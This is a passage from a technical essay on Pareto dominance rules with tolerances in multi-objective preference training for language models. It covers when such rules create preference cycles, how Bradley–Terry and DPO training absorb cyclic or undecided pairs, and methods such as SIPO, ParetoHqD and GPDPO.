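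The proofs below are original derivations from the definition of the tolerance rule and don't come from the works cited. They assume that every tolerance is above zero. Let ε_i be the tolerance on objective i, and divide each score by its tolerance. For two objectives, add the results:

$$T(A) = \frac{r_1(A)}{\varepsilon_1} + \frac{r_2(A)}{\varepsilon_2}$$

If the rule ranks A above B, A gains more than one tolerance on one objective and loses at most one tolerance on the other. So

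$$T(A) - T(B) > 1 - 1 = 0$$

T rises each time we move from a response to one that the rule ranks above it. A cycle would return us to the original response with a higher T, which is impossible because its scores haven't changed. Two objectives therefore can't produce a cycle, however many responses there are.

With three objectives, a response can gain slightly more than one tolerance on one objective and lose up to one on each of the other two, so its total can fall. As the example above shows, this is enough to produce a cycle. The same cycle works for any tolerances if the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0 on each objective are replaced with 1.6, 0.8 and 0 times that objective's tolerance. Adding objectives doesn't rule out the cycle, since the three responses may score equally on all the new ones.

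Three responses can form a cycle only if their scores are fairly close. The changes on each objective add up to zero around the cycle, and none can be a loss of more than ε, so no gain can exceed 2ε. With a tolerance of 0.5, three responses can't form a cycle if any two differ by more than 1.0 on some objective. Longer cycles can contain larger gaps.

With parity, which is less restrictive than a margin tie, two objectives are enough for a cycle. Suppose a worked example and a graph are on a par for clarity, and a warm tone and a formal tone are on a par too. An edit can slightly improve any of these four options without making it better than its alternative.

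| Response | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| D | edited worked example | formal |
| E | worked example | edited warm |
| F | edited graph | warm |
| G | graph | edited formal |

D has a clearer worked example than E, and their tones are on a par. E's warm tone is better than F's, and their explanations are on a par. In the same way, F is better than G on clarity, and G is better than D on tone. Super-Strong Pareto therefore ranks D over E, E over F, F over G and G over D.

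With two objectives, the smallest possible cycle has four responses. A cycle of three has three wins, so at least two must be on the same objective. If D beats E and E beats F on clarity, then D is clearer than F by transitivity, and the rule can't rank F above D to complete the cycle.

Margin ties rule out the four-response cycle too. Let d, e, f and g be the clarity scores. D beats E and F beats G, so d − e and f − g are both greater than ε. But

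$$(d-g)+(f-e) = (d-e)+(f-g) > 2\varepsilon$$

At least one of the gaps d − g and f − e must then be greater than ε, so D and G, or F and E, can't be tied on clarity. Parity has no such limit because it doesn't place the four explanations on a single numerical scale.

### Removing the cycles

A developer can keep the tolerance and prevent cycles by requiring a gain larger than all the permitted losses together. With M objectives, A must still lose no more than ε_i on any objective, but on at least one objective j it must satisfy

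$$r_j(A) - r_j(B) > (M-1)\,\varepsilon_j$$

The gain is now more than M − 1 tolerances, and the losses on the other objectives add up to at most M − 1 tolerances. The total T, extended to all M objectives, therefore rises at every step, and the earlier proof applies. With two objectives, this is the original tolerance rule. With three objectives and a tolerance of 0.5, a response needs a gain of more than 1.0, so the rule no longer ranks A, B and C.

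Requiring a gain of less than (M − 1)ε, where ε is the tolerance, would still allow cycles. Consider a sequence of M responses in which each step gains (M − 1)δ on one objective and loses δ on each of the others. If each objective gains exactly once, the gains and losses cancel and the sequence returns to its start. When δ is just below ε, every loss is within the tolerance and every gain is close enough to (M − 1)ε to meet the lower threshold, so each response ranks below the next.

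This condition gets harder to meet as objectives are added. With ten objectives and a tolerance of 0.5, a response has to gain more than 4.5 on one of them, even if it loses nothing on the other nine. A less restrictive fix keeps the original tolerance rule but also requires T(A) to exceed T(B). This removes only the pairs in which the losses, measured in tolerances, equal or exceed the gains. But T is a sum weighted by 1/ε_i, so developers who turned to a Pareto rule to avoid choosing weights would still be choosing them when they set the tolerances.

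Fixed bins avoid cycles without a weighted sum. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (2020) describes a version from evolutionary optimisation, in which a program improves a set of candidate solutions over many generations. This version divides the space of scores into a grid of boxes and applies the Pareto rule to the boxes. If two solutions fall in the same box, it compares their original scores. With boxes 0.5 wide, A, B and C fall into boxes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so none dominates another.

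Box numbers are ordinary scores with exact ties, so the exact strong rule produces no cycles when applied to them. But boxes, like grades, can separate nearly equal scores. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different boxes, so a response can win on an objective by a difference of 0.02 that a sliding tolerance would ignore.

### Drift over repeated comparisons

Cycles show up only when someone compares a response with an earlier one. If a process compares each new candidate only with the current response, its responses can get steadily worse without any single comparison showing it. For example, suppose the first response scores (1, 1, 1) on three objectives and the tolerance is 0.5. Each new candidate gains 0.6 on one objective and loses 0.5 on the other two, and the objective that gains rotates at each step.

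| Accepted step | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The tolerance rule accepts all six steps, because each raises one objective by more than 0.5 and lowers none by more than 0.5. By the end, every objective has fallen from 1 to 0.2. The rule ranks the start above the end, so the seven candidates form a cycle. This couldn't happen with only two objectives, because T would have risen at each step.

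Parity can lead to the same result in a person's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who chooses a career in music over one in law, then switches to a slightly worse legal career, and later to a musical career worse than her first. Each switch may seem justified because the two options are on a par, but she ends up worse off. Broome replies that someone who chose music over law has already rejected the worse legal career, and should stick with that decision or openly repudiate it. Chang thinks that committing to a career can create new reasons to stay in it. Both replies require the person to remember her earlier choice, but a program that compares only the latest pair of options doesn't use earlier choices.

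A program that forgets the solutions it discards can end up with a worse set, even when its comparisons use exact ties. Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao (2023), in *Multi-Objective Archiving*, study optimisation programs that keep a limited set of good solutions. When no solution in the set dominates another, many of these programs make room by discarding one from a crowded region. In the paper's example, a program with a set of three solutions discards b to admit d, then discards d to admit e. The new set is worse than the original because b dominates e, but the program had already discarded b and could not compare the two.

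In the tolerance example, a developer could catch the decline by comparing each new candidate with the starting one as well as the current one. That check would allow the first step but reject the second, which takes the third objective from 1 to 0. It would stop any objective from falling more than 0.5 below its starting value, though it wouldn't guarantee an overall improvement.

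## What cyclic and undecided comparisons do to a trained model

Cycles and undecided pairs affect a trained model through the scores it learns from them. A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, and DPO in effect does the same. These scores always rank the responses, possibly with ties, even when the comparisons don't.

### Why one score can't represent a cycle

To reproduce a cycle, A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry model also limits how strong the preferences can be. It sets the log-odds of A beating B to r_A − r_B, so the log-odds around any loop add up to zero:

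$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

If A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. People's preferences needn't follow this pattern. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example, in which a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with odds of 2 to 1.

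Suppose the training data contain each comparison in the cycle once. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\log\sigma(r_B-r_C)+\log\sigma(r_C-r_A)\big]$$

With equal scores, the loss is −log ½ ≈ 0.693 per pair, and no other scores give a lower average. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the first two comparisons, with a loss of 0.313 each, but violate the third, with a loss of 2.127, so the average is 0.918.

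The loss from a cycle is identical to the loss from labelling all three pairs one half, whatever the scores. For a score gap d, −log σ(d) equals the half-label loss minus d/2, and the d/2 terms cancel around the cycle. Reversing the cycle gives the same loss. The model therefore learns nothing from these comparisons about which response is better, and they pull the three scores together if other training has separated them. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the model ends up indifferent between A and B even though every label on that pair favours A.

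DPO has the same problem because it also scores each response with a single number, the change in the response's log-probability. At the start of training, the updates cancel exactly because the comparison with B raises A's probability and the comparison with C lowers it by the same amount. The same happens to B and C. If the comparisons are in different batches, the updates cancel only approximately.

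### When part of the cycle is missing

A cycle does more harm when the sample contains only part of it. If one comparison in a cycle of three is missing, the other two form a consistent ranking, and the model learns it.

| Comparisons in the sample | Order the model learns |
|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A | B, C, A |
| C over A, A over B | C, A, B |

Each response comes first in one row and last in another. The model is most confident about the pair missing from its training data. If it learns to prefer A to B and B to C with 90% probability each, it prefers A to C with 98.8% probability, although the missing label would have ranked C above A.

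Uneven sampling can have a similar effect. Suppose A over B and B over C each appear twice and C over A appears once. The best-fitting scores give A a 63% chance of beating B, B a 63% chance of beating C, and A a 74% chance of beating C, which contradicts the only label comparing A and C.

Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. In the version used here, a response's Borda score is the sum of the shares of comparisons it wins against each of the others. Stanford's textbook derives a similar link for DPO but warns that if preferences are intransitive, DPO may not correspond to any clean voting rule. That warning is too broad if every pair appears equally often and the model can fit any scores. At the optimum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the model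 gives a higher score to a response with more wins even when there are cycles. Uneven sampling breaks the link, as in the example above, where each response wins all its comparisons with one rival and none with the other. The Borda scores are therefore equal, yet the model puts A first.

### Undecided pairs labelled one half

Undecided pairs can distort what a model learns even when the comparisons contain no cycle. Suppose three responses have these scores on two objectives: A = (2, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). A dominates B. C scores lower than both on the first objective and higher on the second, so the strong rule leaves its pairs with A and B undecided. If a developer labels each undecided pair one half, the Bradley–Terry fit places C midway between A and B.

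| Pair | Strong Pareto rule | Training label | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A over B | 1 for A | A, 82% |
| A and C | undecided | ½ | A, 68% |
| C and B | undecided | ½ | C, 68% |

The model learns to rank A above C and C above B, although the rule did neither. A model trained with a tie-aware likelihood learns the same order, because that likelihood also uses one score per response and treats C symmetrically. A developer could treat small score gaps as ties, but reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so it would favour A over C.

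The size of this preference depends on which other responses are in the sample, even when A and C stay the same. Without B, the model would give A and C equal scores. With a second copy of B, labelled one half against the first copy, the model prefers A to C 78% of the time instead of 68%.

There is a simple formula for the resulting order. If every pair appears once, a half label counts as half a win, and the model ranks each response by

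$$\text{(number of responses it dominates)} - \text{(number of responses that dominate it)}$$

A scores 1, C scores 0 and B scores −1. The formula can also rank a dominated response above a Pareto-optimal one. Suppose four responses form a chain in which each dominates all those below it, and a fifth conflicts with all four. The second response in the chain dominates two and is dominated by one, so it scores 1. The fifth scores 0 and ranks lower, although nothing dominates it.

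Half labels follow the Pareto-extension rule, which the economist Amartya Sen studied around 1970. It counts x as at least as good as y unless y dominates x, so it treats every undecided pair as indifferent. Strict preference under this rule is the same as dominance, so it is transitive, but indifference is not, as in the earlier painkiller example.

Sen was interested in the Pareto-extension rule because of a theorem by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow showed that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions and always produce a fully transitive ranking. The rule satisfies the other conditions by giving up transitive indifference. A reward model can't give it up, because equality between scores is always transitive. If A ties with C and C ties with B in the data, but A beats B, the model's scores can't match all three comparisons.

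Heitzig offers a reason to avoid half labels in such cases. An undecided person may want to leave the choice to people with more information or more interest in it. A developer should then drop the pair or pass it to another rule. Dropping both undecided pairs here leaves only A over B. The model will still rank C, but based on what it has learned from other prompts rather than on a label that nobody gave.

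### How often people's preferences form cycles

A cycle within a prompt needs at least three responses, so a dataset with two responses per prompt can't contain one. Xiao and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers allow for cycles within one labeller's comparisons, but a labeller who puts all the responses in a single ranking can't produce any. Cycles would have to come from combining several people's rankings or from labelling pairs separately.

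Theoretical estimates of how often cycles occur range from rarely to almost always, depending on the assumptions. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations by drawing random shares for the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these populations had a majority cycle. If people instead rank responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows, even with only three labellers.

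*TASTE* (2026) collected designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced majority cycles in 21.1% of cases. The observed rate was at or below this level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four, including two that concerned typography. With 80 cases per criterion, the other five results are individually inconclusive. Factions with opposed tastes would tend to push the rate above 21.1%, so the designers probably shared a weak common order, and their disagreements were mostly individual noise.

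Even a very large set of human preferences may reveal little about cycles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, compiled 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to questions. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counted as preferred to another if it was posted later but had a higher vote score. Since each answer has one vote score, these comparisons can't form a cycle, whatever the voters thought.

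### Cycles in judgements by language models

Developers often use language models as judges, and cycles in a model's judgments are easier to measure because the model can compare every pair. Jahan and colleagues tested three models on long answers, asking each for its verdict three times and taking the majority. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older models on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions, and showed each model every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of triples with inconsistent preferences. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

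| Judge | Material | Inconsistent triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | long answers | 15.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was thus not much more consistent than random choice. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three models whose responses it compared were similarly good, which suggests that many of the cycles come from close comparisons. Some also come from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because it appears first or second.

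Averaging removes most of these inconsistencies. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. A few cycles appeared when the judge saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for preference training, which learns from the verdicts on individual prompts.

Fewer cycles don't necessarily mean better judgements. In the tests by Jahan and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash had over three times GPT-4o's rate of cycles but agreed with the human preference almost as often, 68.3% of the time against 69.4%. A simple statistical model that predicted preferences from a weighted sum of nine quality scores, such as coherence and completeness, did as well as Gemini. The weighted sum gave each response a single score, so the model could not produce cycles. At least on this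 data, using one score per response doesn't seem to lose much.

### Cycles from a tolerance

None of these studies counted the cycles that a Pareto rule with a tolerance produces. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which compared language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. It used six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length, and took them three at a time. Each metric counted as a vote for the better of two models, or as an abstention if their scores were almost equal. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects.

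That figure is weak evidence about the tolerance rule. Rankings were decided by a majority of the metrics, so one metric could not block a ranking as a large loss does under a Pareto rule. There are also 20 ways to choose three of the six metrics, and a subject counted toward the figure if any three models formed a cycle.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the rate for a Pareto rule. Suppose responses score 0, 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability on each of three independent objectives, and the tolerance is 0.5. The rule ranks 46% of pairs. Three randomly chosen responses form a cycle with probability

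$$\frac{12}{27^3} \approx 0.06\%$$

With five objectives, the probability that three responses form a cycle is about 0.23%. Nine responses to a prompt contain 84 triples, which gives an average of about 0.19 cyclic triples per prompt. Conflicting objectives would probably produce more, because the responses in these cycles gain on one objective and lose on others.

### Removing cycles from the data

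A developer can look for cycles by drawing an arrow between the two responses in each comparison and searching for groups in which every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method to clean training data for language model judges. They asked a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, to compare 14 language models' responses to the same questions. If its verdict changed when the two responses were swapped, they recorded a tie. Within each cyclic group, they ranked responses by number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both sides, and kept only the original verdicts that matched this ranking.

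In a three-way cycle, each response has one win, so the method treats all three pairs as ties and discards their verdicts. This is reasonable because those verdicts would have taught the model nothing about the order of the responses. In a larger group, responses can have different numbers of wins, and the method keeps the verdicts that agree with most of the evidence.

The filter kept about 80% of the data. Yu and colleagues trained small Qwen judges on the full and filtered data and tested them on responses from seven other models. Training on the filtered data reduced the share of responses in cyclic groups from 64.28% to 50.50%. Removing a random 20% had little effect, so the improvement depended on which verdicts they removed. But agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, and on one of the five training sets it didn't rise at all. The filter clearly made the judges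 more consistent, but there is much less evidence that it made them more accurate.

These percentages are far higher than the rates for triples because one loop can put all seven responses to a question in a cyclic group, and because ties count as arrows in both directions. By this measure, the earlier example with A = (2, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2) is entirely cyclic if a developer records undecided pairs as ties. The arrow between A and B runs one way, and the ties with C complete the loop, even though the example contains no cycle of strict preferences. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Max declare ties, its inconsistency score rose on all five test sets, as expected if the measure also counts cases like this.

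The filter would make that example worse. A and C would each have two wins and B would have one, so the method would keep A's win over B and the tie between A and C, but discard the tie between C and B. A model trained on what remains would rank C above B, although the Pareto rule did not. Developers who use this method with a Pareto rule should therefore leave undecided pairs out of the search for cycles.

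Collecting more comparisons can help when deleting them doesn't. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that rankings of language models depended on which baseline every model was compared against. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human-based ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. Because the number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added, they also devised a tournament that places a new model among M others with about log₂ M matchups instead of M. In a preference dataset, comparing every pair would at least prevent a cycle from looking like a consistent ranking because one of its comparisons is missing.

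### Preference models that allow cycles

Another option is to give up the single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model that can represent cycles. One simple way to build such a model is to give each response two coordinates, x and y, and set the log-odds of A beating B to

$$x_A y_B - y_A x_B$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, so their win probabilities still add up to one. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius 2, each beats the next with log-odds of 3.46, or 97% of the time. The average loss on the cycle falls from 0.693 to 0.03.

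Fitting a cycle is useful only if the cycle reflects something real. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested its approach on four sets of cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each, built from UltraFeedback's ratings. It made the cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. These sets can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they don't show how often cycles occur naturally. The ratings on each criterion are consistent, so a model that learned these cycles would reproduce an artifact of switching criteria. Separate scores for honesty and helpfulness would describe the responses better.

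Cycles can also come from mixing several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that this happens when researchers repeatedly ask a language model to choose between options. The model may follow one order in some samples and a different order in others, and the combined choices then look incoherent. A mixture model, which fits several sets of scores and estimates how often each applies, can recover the separate orders. In the example of three equal groups, it could describe each group's preferences without a cycle. But the TASTE results suggest that disagreement doesn't always come from distinct groups. When it doesn't, a mixture model might fit groups to noise.

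Representing a cycle in a model doesn't determine which response to produce. One approach treats the choice as a game in which two players each pick a response and the preferred response wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no single response beats on average. For a cycle of three responses with equally strong preferences, it gives each response a one-third chance, which is almost the same as learning equal scores.

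The two methods can disagree when the preferences in a cycle differ in strength. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks A first because of its large win over B. The equilibrium gives A and B a one-sixth chance each and C a two-thirds chance. A's win over B matters less in the equilibrium because B rarely appears, and C beats A.

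### When training still finds the best response

Xiao and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can identify a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, even when the labels contain cycles among some responses. RLHF trains a language model on scores from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. The proof concerns the reward model and assumes that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, and that the reward model can fit the best score for each response.

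If each pair of responses is compared once, training ranks responses by the number of comparisons they win. With n responses, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other response has fewer, so it ranks first. For example, if W beats A, B and C, which form a cycle among themselves, training keeps raising W's score relative to the others, while A, B and C have equal scores because each wins once. If the labels contain no cycles, ranking by wins recovers the full order.

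The guarantee fails when several people label each pair and training counts every vote. Suppose 41 of 100 people rank three responses W, X, Y, 10 rank them W, Y, X, and 49 rank them X, Y, W. W beats each rival 51 to 49. But X beats Y 90 to 10, so X has the higher Borda score, 1.39 against 1.02, and training puts X first. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the votes on each pair with one label for the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by their number of majority wins, and puts W first. Whether that is better is debatable, since 49 people rank W last and only 10 rank X last.

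Pareto rules rarely meet the assumption that every pair has a label. If a developer drops undecided pairs, a response that would beat all the others may never be compared with some of them. For example, the sample might contain only W over A, C over A and C over B. Even if people would prefer W to C, the first DPO update pushes C's score up twice as hard as W's, because C has two wins and W has one. Half labels cover every pair, but they count each undecided pair as half a win for each response, which is how A came to rank above C. The theorem also doesn't help when a cycle includes all the leading responses, because then there is no Condorcet winner.

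## Using Pareto dominance to choose training comparisons

A Pareto rule doesn't rank pairs on which the preference signals conflict, so a developer who trains with one has to decide how to handle those pairs. Researchers have variously dropped them, written new responses to replace them, removed individual responses whose rewards disagree, or trained on the conflicting pairs anyway.

The three refusals of the phishing request show how these approaches differ. A and B are both more helpful and more harmless than C. A is more helpful than B but less harmless.

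### Keeping the pairs that agree

The simplest approach keeps the pairs A–C and B–C and drops A–B. *Reward Consistency* (2025) does roughly this. Vu and colleagues describe it as selecting samples whose preferences agree across objectives. If "agree" means that every objective strictly favours the same response, this is the weak Pareto rule, so a tie on any objective excludes the pair. If ties are allowed, it is the strong rule. Neither rule can produce a cycle from numerical scores.

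Li and colleagues tested how training changes with the share of conflicting pairs. They drew subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on them with two methods based on DPO. The first, DPO soups, trains one copy of the model for each objective and averages the copies' parameters. The second, MODPO, trains on one objective's pairs and adjusts the loss to account for the others. Both methods assign a weight to each objective, and varying these weights produces a series of models that trace a trade-off curve between two objectives. The objectives were correctness and verbosity on HelpSteer, and helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails.

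The curves fell as the share of conflicts rose, for every method, dataset and model tested. At 90% conflicts, DPO soups did little better than the model before preference training. The losses were larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity.

A drawback of subsets with fewer conflicts was that changing the weights made less difference to the model. With DPO soups, if no pairs conflict, the helpfulness copy and the harmlessness copy train on the same pairs with the same labels. They should end up nearly identical, so averaging them gives much the same model at any weight.

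The test shows that these two methods learn more from an agreeing pair than from a conflicting one, but it doesn't show that conflicting pairs do harm. Because the subsets are the same size, each conflicting pair replaces an agreeing one. In a subset of 1,000 pairs, moving from 0% to 90% conflicts cuts the number of agreeing pairs from 1,000 to 100, which would lower the curve even if the conflicting pairs had no effect. A developer with 100 agreeing pairs and 900 conflicting ones still wouldn't know whether to discard the 900.

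### Writing a response that beats both

Li and colleagues think conflicting pairs are too common to discard, so their method, SIPO, replaces them. For A and B, it would look for a new response D that scores above A's 11.81 on helpfulness and above B's 18.50 on harmlessness. SIPO works in five steps.

1. Train one model for each objective with DPO.
2. Sample new responses by blending these models' next-word predictions at several different weights.
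3. Have the blended models review each response and rewrite it.
4. Keep a response only if it scores higher than both originals on every objective. The scores come from the DPO models themselves, including some that merge the objectives. If several responses pass, keep the one with the highest average.
5. Train with DPO to prefer D to A and D to B, with an extra term that raises the probability of D directly.

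Li and colleagues call D "Pareto-optimal", but they require it to beat both A and B under the weak rule. The usual definition requires only that nothing dominates a response, so A and B may both already qualify. Ties are rare among scores of this kind, but they are common in the original HelpSteer data, where Li and colleagues excluded every pair that tied on correctness or verbosity. The new comparisons can't form a cycle, because D is preferred in both and A and B are never compared with each other.

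Despite the strict requirement, the search often succeeded. Li and colleagues obtained 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails samples and 369 from 582 HelpSteer samples. When separate reward models scored the BeaverTails responses, the new ones were on average far more harmless than the safer originals but 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful originals. If every new response had been better than both originals on both objectives, average helpfulness would have risen too, so by these scores some of the supposed dominance pairs were evidently still conflicts.

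Training on the new pairs still helped. Li and colleagues report average gains on BeaverTails of 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. Leaving out the filter hurt results more than leaving out the rewriting. When they gave SIPO agreeing pairs instead of conflicting ones, it brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than blending the models' predictions without further training. This suggests that the gains didn't come simply from training the model on more of its own output.

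### Sorting a whole dataset

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses dominance to choose individual responses for a model to imitate. It scores every response in a dataset with two or three reward models and applies the strong rule to all the responses at once. It selects the Pareto-optimal responses, then those that are Pareto-optimal among the rest, and so on until it has at least 550.

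They then train 11 models, each for a different set of weights. For each model, they draw a line through the space of scores, from the point with the best score on every reward towards a compromise that reflects the weights, and pick the 100 responses closest to the line. The method uses no preference pairs, so cycles can't form, and responses with identical scores fall into the same layer. A very helpful but harmful response can survive the filter alongside a harmless but unhelpful one, and the two will usually go to different models. In a second stage, some of the trained models answer 10,000 more prompts, and another 50 examples are selected for each model in the same way.

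This design compares responses to different prompts, which is its weakness. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so preference data don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. An ordinary reply to a friendly greeting might dominate an excellent reply to a dangerous request. The filter may therefore select easy prompts as well as good responses.

The results are still good. Gu and colleagues counted an output as collapsed if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. On HH-RLHF, 7% of their models' outputs collapsed, compared with 14% to 50% for five other methods. Their models also covered a wider and better range of trade-offs, and the whole procedure took 56 GPU-hours, compared with at least 132 for the alternatives.

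Pareto dominance probably had little to do with the lower collapse rate. After training on the full dataset, 35.7% of outputs collapsed, compared with 6.1% after the first stage of Gu and colleagues' method. When they chose the 100 responses for each model by weighted sum instead, the rate was 6.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a few high-scoring examples.

The Pareto filter does help with the range of trade-offs. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). None dominates another, but the middle one never has the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, its sum is always 0.4, and one of the others always gets at least 0.5. Gu and colleagues built a subset of HH-RLHF with a gap of this kind, and selection by weighted sum took no examples from the middle.

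### Rewards within a group

In reinforcement learning the model produces new responses as it trains, so developers can't sort the pairs beforehand. With several rewards, GRPO usually adds them up and compares each response's total with the group's average. GDPO, a 2026 variant, first subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, then adds the results and rescales them across the batch. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this prevents different combinations of rewards from getting the same advantage.

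A third method, GD²PO, starts from GDPO's advantages and removes any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. The table shows the results of all three methods for A, B and C with equal weights, before any rescaling across the batch.

| Response | Helpfulness advantage | Harmlessness advantage | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | removes it |
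| B | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | removes it |
| C | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.8 | keeps it |

GRPO ranks A first because the helpfulness scores vary about three times as much as the harmlessness scores. GDPO gives both rewards the same spread, so it ranks B slightly ahead.

Neither GRPO nor GDPO uses a Pareto rule. GDPO scores each response by a weighted sum of its rewards, where each reward's weight is one divided by its standard deviation in the group. The ranking within a group therefore has no cycles, and two responses tie only if their totals are equal. Because the weights are positive, a dominated response never gets a higher advantage than the response that dominates it. But the weights change from group to group, so the same two responses could rank in opposite orders in different groups.

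Equalising the spread can also magnify noise. In an example from He and colleagues, the responses barely differ on a reward the model has already learned. GDPO turns fluctuations of 0.05 into advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 it gives a real difference on the other reward. This reverses the order of two responses.

He et al. also compared the methods on the ToolRL training task, with rewards for format and correctness. On a newer version of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, GDPO beat GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.82% against 32.55%) but scored lower with a 3-billion-parameter one (35.58% against 36.27%). Normalising rewards separately doesn't seem to improve results reliably.

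GD²PO's filter is closer to a Pareto rule. It treats an advantage of zero as neutral, so it keeps a response only if the response dominates the group's average scores, is dominated by them or equals them. This applies the strong rule to a real response and an imaginary average one. In the phishing example, the filter keeps only C. The update lowers C's probability, and the method scales this update down to a third of its size because one of the three responses remains.

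The average depends on which responses the model sampled, so the filter can treat the same response differently in different groups. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens, using fixed responses to 128 tool-calling prompts. Enlarging the group from 4 responses to 64 changed the filter's decision in 16.19% of cases with two rewards and 27.09% with three. In groups of 4, replacing the other responses changed 9.15% of decisions with two rewards and 15.92% with three.

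### Recovering comparisons from the removed responses

GD²PO does not use the fact that A and B both beat C. Xu and colleagues' method, GPDPO, keeps GD²PO's filter but adds these comparisons to training. It applies the strong rule to every pair in the group and selects the dominance pairs in which the filter removed at least one response. In the example, it selects A–C and B–C and leaves A–B undecided.

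To turn a pair into an update, GPDPO first measures how far training has changed the model's probability of each response:

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response (a token is a word or part of one), and π_old is the model that generated the group. For a dominating response y_w and a dominated response y_l, the pair loss is

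$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big)$$

The method averages this over all the selected pairs in a batch and adds it to GD²PO's ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$$

Xu and colleagues set both β and λ to 0.1.

The pair loss resembles DPO, but it divides by the length of the response, compares the model with its own most recent version instead of a frozen starting model, and changes the probabilities of only the responses that the filter removed. The surviving response in a pair is a fixed point of comparison, so the pairs A–C and B–C raise the probabilities of A and B, while the ordinary loss lowers C's.

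With β this small, each pair gives almost the same push however well the model has learned it. Even if y_w gained a full unit of u over y_l, which would be a very large change, σ would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52. The total push on a removed response is therefore roughly proportional to the number of responses it dominates minus the number that dominate it. Half labels led to the same formula and have the same side effect. Two conflicting responses can get different pushes, even though the rule didn't rank them, because they compare differently with the rest of the group.

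GPDPO treats two rewards as tied only if they are equal, though its code allows a difference of 10⁻⁸ between normalised rewards to absorb rounding errors. Because ties must be exact, the pairs can't form a cycle.

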